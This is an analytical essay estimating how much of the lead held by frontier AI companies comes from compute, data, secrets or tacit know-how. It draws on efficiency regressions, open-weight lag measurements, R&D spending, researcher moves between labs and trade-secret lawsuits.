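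This works neatly only if a method saves the same proportion of computing in training runs of every size. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A method that greatly helps a closed company may therefore help a developer with a tenth of the computing much less, even if that developer understands it perfectly.

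### Adding up a list of secrets

A disclosure-based gap estimate starts with a list of what closed developers withhold, such as data mixtures or details of reinforcement learning. The analyst estimates the factor by which each item cuts the compute needed, multiplies these factors and compares the product with the whole gap. In the invented example below, a closed developer has 12 times an open developer's effective compute. Because the factors multiply, each item's share of the gap is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of 12.

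| Source of the lead | Factor | Share of the gap on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 4 | 56% |
| Listed secrets | 2 | 28% |
| Unexplained | 1.5 | 16% |
| Total | 12 | 100% |

The last 16% would include any tacit knowledge, since unwritten skill appears on no list, but it would also include any secret that the analyst hadn't heard of. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that every frontier company regularly finds small improvements worth about 1.2 times, sometimes finds one worth 2, and occasionally one worth 10. Two unlisted improvements of 1.2 times would multiply to 1.44 and account for nearly all of the unexplained part, and an engineer might be able to describe each in a paragraph.

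Published methods can also add to the unexplained part. Suppose that the closed developer publishes a method that triples its own efficiency, and that the open developer copies it but gets only 70% of the gain on a log scale. The copier's gain is

3^0.7 ≈ 2.2,

so it falls short by a factor of 3/2.2, or about 1.4. An analyst who sees that both developers use the method would record no difference between them. The 1.4 therefore appears on no list of secrets, although in this example it could make up most of the unexplained 1.5. The copier may lack the skill to use the method well, which would be tacit knowledge. It may also have unsuitable chips, or train at a scale where the method helps less.

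Other errors make the unexplained part too small. The factor of 2 might come from two secrets on the list, each worth a factor of about 1.41. If open developers have already rediscovered one of them without announcing it, the secrets explain only a factor of 1.41 in the gap, so the unexplained factor rises to about 2.1 and its share from 16% to 30%.

Estimates can even count engineers' skill as compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* describes a hypothetical company whose chips run at 60% of their rated speed. When the company buys more chips, this figure drops to 40% because they are harder to connect, and its engineers work it back up to 60%. The engineers have made the chips 1.5 times as productive, but an analyst who counts the operations performed will record the whole increase as compute. If the analyst also credits the engineers with a gain of 1.5, that gain is counted twice.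 The essay suggests that Amodei's estimate of overall progress, about fourfold a year, includes some double counting of this kind.

The same essay's values for individual items are rough, even for public techniques. It credits mixture-of-experts designs with a gain of 2 or 3 times, five smaller changes with less than 1.5 times altogether, and everything else in the core training method with perhaps another 2. It calls methods of handling long texts very important but gives no figure for them, and it argues that some changes, including reinforcement learning, can't really be measured as efficiency. Its author admits to having no experience training language models. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts the gain from the Muon optimizer alone at about 2 times. If informed readers disagree this much about techniques that anyone can test, an unexplained factor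 of 1.5 is well within the list's margin of error.

### A regression on 809 models

Statistics offer a way to estimate differences between developers without listing their secrets. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using the equation

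ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual,

where *y* is the score after a correction for guessing. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures how much better one company's models do than their compute and date would predict. The residual is whatever is peculiar to a single model. Mertens and colleagues estimated β at 0.789, so a developer effect can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

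compute factor = 10^(developer effect/0.789).

DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 means that a typical small developer would have needed about 2.3 times as much compute to match a DeepSeek model. The table gives this multiple for each published effect and shows whether the effect is statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers | Distinguishable? |
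|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 61 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| Qwen | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | No |
| DeepSeek | 2 | No |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers do have a "secret sauce". Their results support lasting differences between developers but show little about the open-closed gap. The highest factors belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, which are known for efficient small models with open weights. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are very uncertain, partly because they rely on a third party's guesses about training compute, which the companies don't publish. A rough 95% range for OpenAI, treating β as exact, runs from one-fifth to more than 500 times a small developer's efficiency.

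Their best-known result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They reached it by splitting the best models' scores into the parts of the equation. Compute accounted for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Between the two models, estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold and the left-hand side of the equation rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the entire rise, while shared progress added 0.7, developer effects added 0.3 and the residual subtracted 1.3. These figures also imply that GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

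A wrong guess about GPT-4.5's compute would look much the same. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1 and the residual would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the third party's compute guesses, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best final model, and report that compute still mattered most. But the contributions they list for this check add up to 1.2, their stated total is 2.5, and the two scores give about 1.8, so the check needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

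Even if the 80% to 90% is right, it explains why the best models of 2025 beat the best models of 2023. Over that period compute grew so much that no difference in skill could compete with it. Two developers releasing models in the same month differ far less in compute. Suppose that one has 10 times as much as the other. The point estimates would also make OpenAI about 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, which would give it 46 times the effective compute, and efficiency would account for

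log(4.6)/log(46) ≈ 40%

of the gap. The 4.6 is too uncertain to take seriously as a measurement, but the calculation shows that know-how can matter a lot between rivals while contributing little to progress over several years.

Know-how also mattered more for small models. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold during the study, and developer effects and shared progress contributed about equally to the drop.

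### What a developer effect contains

The developer effect that Mertens and colleagues estimate includes a company's fine-tuning methods, good datasets, teacher models (larger models whose outputs help train smaller ones) and "engineering excellence". A fine-tuning method may be a secret that could be written down in a page. A dataset is property that its owner could sell to a rival or withhold, and the rival wouldn't need to learn anything to acquire it. Only engineering excellence sounds like tacit knowledge, and some of that may be software that the company could copy.

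Data may account for a large part of the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI argues that better data, rather than better algorithms, could explain most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

Some developers also prepare their models for the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, because the developer uses knowledge of the task and not the test questions, but shows that it still distorts comparisons between models. A company that does more of it would have a larger developer effect without being better at training in general.

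The developer effects are averages, and models from the same company varied widely around them. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for company and release period. On a mathematics benchmark the difference was 186-fold, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had tailored particular models to mathematics.

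A company's engineers presumably don't forget their skills between one model and the next, so stable know-how can't explain a 41-fold spread. Some of the spread must come from models built for different purposes and from errors in the compute estimates. Luck, a discovery made halfway through the study, or tacit knowledge that only one team has may also contribute. The data don't distinguish these explanations.

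Experiments that the regression leaves out may also explain some of the spread. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes a case from after the study ended. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing it probably took more in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who counted only the final runs would attribute the difference to efficiency. OpenAI may have known more by the time it trained GPT-5, but it gained much of that knowledge from experiments whose compute is missing from that comparison.

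### Companies choose their compute

The division between compute and know-how has another weakness, which *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies in earlier studies of this type. Companies decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods perform in small experiments. Compute and know-how therefore move together, but researchers running a regression can observe only the compute.

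Suppose that ten times more compute by itself adds 0.60 to the left-hand side of the equation, and that companies save their best methods for their largest runs. If a run ten times larger also tends to use methods that are twice as efficient, those methods add another 0.60 × log₁₀(2), or 0.18. The regression estimate for a tenfold increase in compute would then be 0.78, and nearly a quarter of the apparent effect of scale would come from know-how. Developer effects don't remove this problem, because it arises among the models of a single company.

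The bias can also go the other way. A company with excellent methods may not pay for a huge training run if a modest one already beats its competitors. Excellent methods would then be paired with less compute, and the regression would understate the effect of scale.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement in data efficiency of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when hidden quality and the amount of data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill warns that the exact numbers depend on assumptions about how much hidden quality varies, but real data suggest the problem may be large. In controlled experiments, the exponent that describes how much additional data helps was about 0.37, while an influential regression on published models put it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference would mean the regression overstated algorithmic progress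 roughly ninefold, though the two kinds of study differ in other ways.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Measuring the gap in months avoids guessing anyone's compute. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that needs no information about compute or release dates. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher outright. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

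Other groups have used different tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked at computer security. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports results from a British government institute that also looked at computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's work, includes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built furniture.

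| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Semafor | Computer security, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Computer security, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

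The lag also depends on the day it is measured. The leading open-weight model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its weights came out on 4 November, it matched a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

These figures probably understate how far behind open developers are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Closed companies also don't release some of their strongest models. And the gap is measured from a closed model's release, which may be long after the company learned how to make it.

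The lag between open-weight and closed models is a poor test of published recipes. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The companies behind these models also have secrets and unwritten skills, so their success doesn't show what an outsider could do with their papers alone. Their lags also vary widely. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the closed frontier at its release on 1 December. That is roughly twice Kimi's lag and puts Ergo about three months behind Kimi, even though Amazon has plenty of chips.

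A lag can be turned into effective compute if one knows how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose that training compute at the frontier grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Effective compute would then grow 40-fold a year, and a four-month lag would correspond to a gap of

40^(4/12) ≈ 3.4.

Using the ends of the range for efficiency gives gaps of 2 and 5.8. Both are smaller than the difference in computing power, since many open developers have about a tenth of a frontier company's compute, according to Epoch AI. If a developer with a tenth of the compute is 3.4 times behind, it gets about three times as much from each unit of compute as the leader does.

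On this calculation, the open developers' know-how appears to be better than the leader's. But following takes fewer resources than leading, particularly when the follower can train on the leader's outputs. These savings may shrink the gap enough to hide a lack of skill among the followers. The lag alone therefore can't show that the closed companies have little tacit knowledge, though it does suggest that any tacit advantage they have isn't enough to keep well-funded rivals more than several months behind on what benchmarks measure.

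### What an insider's information is worth

Another estimate in months comes from asking what someone would learn by joining a closed company. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck compares an employee's access to private information with a crystal ball that shows what outsiders will know *n* months from now. Buck's median guess is that the two are equally useful when *n* is about 2.5. Staff at AI companies gave Buck similar answers, but nobody has done a proper survey.

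The guess is about information that helps make AI safe, and the outsider is a well-connected researcher who already hears rumours and talks to company staff. Buck thinks the most valuable private information is about how companies train their models to behave well and how they respond to problems, and he ranks knowledge of algorithms and architecture last. An engineer at a rival company who wanted to build a stronger model would rank these the other way round, and might value the same access very differently.

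The guess also leaves out skill. An employee who spent a year watching training runs would learn to judge them, but Buck counts only the information that the employee could see. Even a perfect crystal ball would reveal only what eventually becomes public, so the 2.5 months measure usefulness rather than how long secrets take to get out.

Buck addresses capabilities more directly, arguing that AI companies have little secret sauce, because open-weight models are close behind despite having less compute and worse data. Buck concedes in a footnote that these models probably learned a good deal from the outputs of closed ones. Buck also notes that some secrets have lasted much longer than 2.5 months. For example, OpenAI kept the work behind o1 private for about ten months.

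Buck's estimate of 2.5 months is one person's judgement about information for safety research, while Epoch AI's estimate of four months comes from comparing the scores of finished models. The 1.5-month difference between them is therefore not a measure of tacit knowledge.

### The price of finding out

A company that lacks a piece of knowledge can often learn it by running experiments, so its spending on experiments gives some idea of what missing knowledge costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), two Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public. For each company, they estimated the share of research compute spending that went to the final runs that produced released models.

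| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Other research spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

If the smaller companies could learn everything they needed from papers, rumours and the leaders' models, they could skip most of their experiments and spend the money on final training runs. The share of spending that MiniMax devotes to final runs partly fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about the cost of its video models, and leaving those out of the final runs lowers its share to about 12%.

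The unexplained spending is a rough upper limit on what each company paid in compute that year for knowledge it didn't already have. For Z.ai, the limit is about $189 million. The true amount must be lower because the same money also paid for generating training data, models that Z.ai never released and ideas that were new to everyone. Experiments also waste more computing time than final runs because chips sit idle while engineers fix failed jobs. The limit covers only compute spent on knowledge that Z.ai tried to gain, so it excludes salaries and the price of knowledge that Z.ai still lacks.

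As in the example of the 20 unstated choices, we couldn't tell from a high price whether the missing knowledge had been kept secret or left out by mistake. If that knowledge were an engineer's instinct, Z.ai might spend the money and get a long list of results without gaining the instinct.

### What developers could disclose

Knowing how many attempts were behind each model would help most in interpreting the 41-fold spread within companies. If that spread were entirely luck and followed a normal distribution on a log scale, a company that trained ten models and released only the best would, on average, release one about nine times as efficient as its typical attempt. An outsider would see a large developer effect that came only from persistence and a larger budget. Outsiders could recognize this if companies reported how hard each result was to get, as Collins proposes scientists do.

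Records of failed runs would improve estimates of what missing knowledge costs. If Z.ai reported which experiments had repeated something other companies already knew, an analyst could separate the cost of catching up from the cost of new research. The settings and results of failed runs would also help estimate the value of individual methods, because published models mostly reflect methods that worked.

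Full logs would make a controlled experiment possible, the kind of evidence Whitfill recommends. Three equally able teams would get the same chips and data, and each would try to match an existing model. One team would have only the paper. Another would also have the code and complete logs, including the failures. The third would have all of this and could question the original engineers. Suppose the first team were 5 times less efficient than the original team, the second 2 times and the third 1.2 times. The code and logs would then improve efficiency by a factor of 2.5, and talking to the engineers would improve it by a further factor of about 1.7.

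If the logs were complete, that 1.7 would directly measure unwritten knowledge. To find out how much of it could be written down, the organisers could transcribe the engineers' answers and give them to a fourth team that wasn't allowed to ask questions. If the fourth team did as well as the third, the engineers could have written the knowledge down. A closed company could run a small version of this test without publishing anything, by asking new employees to repeat an old training run from the files.

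## What moves when researchers change laboratories

A rival can also hire the engineers instead of obtaining the files. Four of the twelve links in Collins's laser study involved someone moving for a long period, and AI companies recruit from one another constantly. What recruits bring depends on the kind of knowledge their previous laboratory had.

### What each kind of knowledge predicts

Relational knowledge is the easiest to move, because anyone who has it can explain it. An engineer who knows which three of 20 settings matter could tell new colleagues in a minute. Trained judgement stays with the person who has it until others acquire it by working alongside them. Collective knowledge lies in a group's working habits, such as who checks the data, whose doubts can stop a run, and which small experiments everybody trusts. A recruit can describe these habits but can't carry them out alone.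 The predictions in the table are inferences from Collins's definitions.

| Kind of knowledge | What has to move | What the new employer should see | If the recruit leaves again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | One person, or one conversation | A quick gain from the first recruit, and little more from others who know the same things | The employer keeps the knowledge |
| Somatic (here, trained judgement) | The person, for as long as colleagues need to learn by practice | A gain mainly on projects the recruit works on | The employer loses whatever nobody else has learned |
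| Collective | Enough of a team to keep its working habits | Little from one recruit, much more from a group | The habits weaken and may disappear |

The predictions can be very far apart. Suppose that three engineers know how to rescue a failing run, and that each has a one-in-five chance of joining a particular rival. If any one of them could explain the rescue, the rival's chance of learning it is

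1 − (4/5)³ ≈ 49%.

If the rescue works only when all three do it together, the chance is

(1/5)³ = 0.8%.

A rival that knows who the three are can make offers to all of them, which may be one reason companies like to hire several people from the same team.

Some groups that share tacit knowledge are larger than a company. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* reprints a 2025 Wall Street Journal passage in which a researcher describes "tribal knowledge" that rivals could hardly replicate. But the passage also describes researchers from competing companies living together in San Francisco group houses and discussing papers. Knowledge shared in those houses would help all the companies nearby against a developer in Hangzhou or Paris, but it could not explain why one San Francisco company is ahead of another.

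### Separating knowledge from talent

Companies try to hire able people, which makes the effect of hiring hard to interpret. If a firm improves after recruiting a star, the star may have brought knowledge from the old employer or may be good at the job. Economists have found ways to tell these explanations apart, though in other industries.

Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, measured how much more firms cite an inventor's old patents after hiring the inventor. They matched each old patent with a similar one by an inventor who had not moved, then compared how often the hiring firm cited the two before and after the move. The firm's citations of its new employee's old patents rose by about 219%, to roughly 3.2 times what they would otherwise have been. Merely gaining a talented employee would have given the firm no particular reason to build on that person's earlier inventions.

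Almost half of the increase came from the recruits, who kept building on their own ideas. Singh and Agrawal had thought that this share might fall quickly as colleagues picked up what the recruit knew, but it was surprisingly persistent. Colleagues therefore learned something, but much of the knowledge stayed with the recruit. The old patents were public, and the hiring firm could have read them before it hired anyone, so either the text was not enough or nobody had noticed that it was useful.

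The matched patents control for a whole field becoming popular, but they control less well for the possibility that a firm had already decided to pursue one inventor's line of work and hired the inventor for that reason. Citations also record what people know about and choose to mention, which is only loosely related to skill.

In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) asked how much of a star's performance stays behind when the star changes employers. They studied leading security analysts, who advise investors on shares and whom investors rank every year. Analysts who moved did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest for those who moved alone or went to a firm with weaker capabilities. Those who moved with colleagues, or went to a stronger firm, showed no significant decline.

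The result suggests that part of a star's performance depended on the team or firm, since talent alone would have served a star equally well anywhere. This fits the prediction for collective knowledge, but the stars who took colleagues along may have differed in other ways, such as having better offers or employers who had planned more carefully for their arrival.

Early deaths avoid this problem because they don't happen for business reasons. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked American tax and patent records to follow inventors whose co-inventors had died early. Eight years later, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent count was 15% lower. Jaravel and colleagues ruled out general disruption at the firm as the main cause. The loss was concentrated in close-knit teams and stemmed from experience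 of working together. The survivors still had their own skills and could still read everything the pair had written, so they had lost something that existed only between particular people or in the head of the one who died.

These studies suggest that an AI company would get useful knowledge from a single recruit but absorb only part of it, and that it would get more from hiring a group together than from hiring the same people one by one. None of the studies measured a business in which recruits also leave behind a huge computing cluster and years of private code, so AI researchers could lose more of their effectiveness when they move. They could also lose less, since most of the big laboratories now use similar tools.

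### A laboratory founded by leavers

Thinking Machines Lab looks like a natural experiment in moving a team. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it with several other former OpenAI employees. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. By January 2026, it had released one product, a service for fine-tuning open models, along with some research papers (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

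The team then began to lose co-founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta late in 2025, and in January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another early member. Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph, so part of the group stayed together. A fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, left that summer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a report that Weng was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI systems to improve later ones.

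Kahn and Goldman give several likely reasons for the January departures. Established companies could offer more cash, less risky shares and far more chips. One former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff emphasized pay, but also mentioned frustration with the company's product direction. None of these reasons involves forgetting how to train a model. A team can take a great deal of know-how with it and still lack the means to use it. It is unclear how hard the company had tried to build a frontier model in its first year, so the case can't show whether the know-how survived the move.

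In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Neither company needed to hire them to learn about the inventions that made them famous. The Transformer paper dates from 2017, and the RoseTTAFold group had come fairly close to AlphaFold 2 without Jumper's help. The companies must have wanted something else, perhaps recent knowledge of Google's models, the judgement to pick the next good idea, or just two exceptionally able people. It is too early to see any effect on the companies' models, and any effect would be hard to separate from that of everything else they are doing.

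Moves also destroy some knowledge. Axios points out that research depends on trust and on teams that work together for a long time, and that departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. The old laboratory can therefore lose more than the new one gains. In the three-engineer example, the rescue needs all three engineers, so if one left for a rival, neither laboratory could perform it.

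### Meta as a test case

Meta attempted the most expensive transfer of this kind. It had money and chips, but its Llama 4 models of April 2025 had disappointed many users. That June it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang and began recruiting. Fortune carried a Bloomberg report that Meta had hired Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren from OpenAI, where Yu had led the perception team. Days later, CNBC published a memo in which Mark Zuckerberg listed eleven recruits, most from OpenAI and others from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kahn and Goldman mention reports of pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

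The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the hiring spree. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it behind only three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The group had released three more versions by early September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the version then on general release a score of 61, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked a preview version behind only two models, both from Anthropic.

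Only scores in the same column of this table can be compared, because the index changed. The first Muse Spark scored 52 in April, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives it 43.

| Model | Score as given in April | Score as given in July and August | Score as given in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April) | 52 | 43 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | – | 51 | 53 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | – | 54 | 57 |
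| Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | – | – | 61 |

Meta gained 8 points between April and July on a constant scale, though comparing each model's score on release would suggest no progress. The rankings also allow a rough estimate of Meta's lag behind OpenAI. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GPT-5.4, which was already out in April, so Meta was at least three months behind. In September, version 1.3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been out for at least seven weeks.

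An overall index hides some weaknesses. *Life After Llama* notes that the first Muse Spark led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools). In July, Fortune (2026) reported that version 1.1 still trailed the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on one coding measure. These weaknesses may be because agentic skill depends on large private collections of training tasks. A recruit may know how to build such a collection but can't bring the old employer's along. Artificial Analysis attributes much of the improvement in September to agentic work, which would make sense if Meta had taken a year to build its own collection, though this is a guess.

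Meta hired experienced people and seemed to be close to the frontier within 15 months, but a lot else changed at the same time, so the hiring may not explain all of its progress. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, Wang's company, which prepares training data. Its capital spending, much of it on data centres, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. It had new managers and a redesigned architecture. It also stopped releasing the weights of its main model, which would not have improved the model but gave rivals less to study. The recruits may have suggested some of these changes, in which case their effects would be partly due to the hiring.

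Results from two other companies weaken the case that the recruits were essential. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that Meta's model scored 54 in August, the same as Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's xAI. Yet all 11 of xAI's original co-founders had left by June, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 57, and Kahn and Goldman note that the young Chinese laboratories don't compete for the same people as the American ones.

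Both comparisons are imperfect. The founders of xAI may have left their know-how behind in code and in colleagues they had trained, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. Still, a company that had bought a famous team, one that had lost its founders and one that had hired from a separate pool all ended up within a few points of one another. That would be surprising if irreplaceable knowledge held by a few people determined which companies were near the frontier.

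Meta could learn more from its own records by comparing the projects that recruits joined with similar ones they did not join, and checking whether any difference remained after a recruit left. It should have some cases to study, since Axios reports that several of the prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

### DeepSeek's workforce

DeepSeek is a useful contrast to Meta because it built strong models with little obvious hiring from the American companies. In a study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to the V4 paper of April 2026. Of the 271 whose past affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had held an American affiliation at some point.

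Records are missing for the other 85 authors. If all of them had also stayed in China, the share would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. In either case, much of the staff had probably never worked beside anyone at a leading American laboratory.

DeepSeek's core team looks more international than the rest of its researchers. Johnston and Zegart identify a key team of 31 people who appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them are known to have spent their entire careers in China. The 80 authors with American affiliations are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations. A few people with foreign experience could have taught the others a lot, so the 53.5% doesn't prove that DeepSeek developed its know-how alone.

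An affiliation abroad doesn't show what a researcher learned there. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that 24% of contributors had ties to the United States and that 63% of these had spent only a year there, which leaves about 9% of contributors with a longer stay. An affiliation may also mean time at a university, where a researcher would learn how people in the field think but not how OpenAI runs reinforcement learning. Carrigan found much the same pattern among the founders of nuclear programmes.

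Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Epoch AI says that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. These findings can both be true because Johnston and Zegart started from people who had written papers for DeepSeek, which leaves out nearly everyone who went to America and stayed. Their figure describes how DeepSeek found its staff and can't be used to estimate how many researchers America loses.

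Epoch AI is sceptical that hiring helps the followers much more than the leaders. Some people have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction, and many leave universities for the richest laboratories. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A leader can therefore hire the person who made a follower's best discovery, though it may not need to if the follower has published the method.

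DeepSeek's record is evidence against the strong claim that nobody can build a near-frontier model without first hiring people from frontier companies. It is weaker evidence about how much those people would help. DeepSeek might have moved faster with ten engineers from OpenAI, and no list of affiliations can show whether it would have.

### What trade-secret law can stop

American trade-secret law covers information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Workers remain free to use their general skill and experience. Under the federal statute, a judge can't forbid someone to take a new job but can restrict what they do there, though only on evidence that they may misuse a secret, not merely because of what they know.

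The legal boundary roughly follows Collins's categories. An engineer who takes no documents can still break the law by reciting a memorised data mixture to a new employer. But the owner has to say what the secret is. A company can do that for concealed knowledge, such as the proportions of the mixture, but hardly for a habit that nobody on the team has recognised or an engineer's feel for a loss curve.

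American law can protect the result of expensive research showing that a method does not work. In the earlier example of 20 unstated choices, knowing that 17 don't matter cuts a rival's search from 41 runs to 7. But misuse of this knowledge is difficult to prove, because the old employer would have to show that somebody misused a secret by not running an experiment. An engineer who watched the original experiments can't forget them, and may steer new colleagues away from a failed method without mentioning it.

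Musk's xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models as he was leaving for OpenAI, and it sued OpenAI the next month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Lin found xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time.

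The amended complaint focused on a presentation that the engineer gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted his knowledge of it. Lin dismissed the complaint on 15 June 2026 and did not allow xAI to amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin considered asking about past work a routine part of hiring. Lin wrote that a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work."

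The ruling leaves open whether any secrets changed hands. Lin held that xAI had not alleged enough to show that OpenAI induced the engineer to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's staff knew he might have done so. OpenAI says that he never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI's separate case against the engineer, who denies wrongdoing, was still going on in June. The ruling still has a large practical effect, because an interview about past work is the sort of conversation that can pass on relational knowledge. A candidate who says "we spent most of our time on the graders" may have revealed no secret, but an attentive interviewer learns which part of the work to investigate.

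Even when someone takes a secret, the owner may struggle to show that a rival used it. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a post by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, contrasts AI with products that show visible signs of copying. In one software case, a court let a claim go ahead because the plaintiff alleged that the rival's program had the same oddities and bugs as its own. A finished language model reveals very little about the learning rate or data order used to train it.

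### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware chief and another former Apple engineer in July 2026, alleging that they had taken secrets about the design and manufacture of devices. The dispute concerns hardware, not model training, but it shows what the law restricts when many employees leave for a competitor. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of people from a competitor is legal in California, but that it would be a problem if they took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them.

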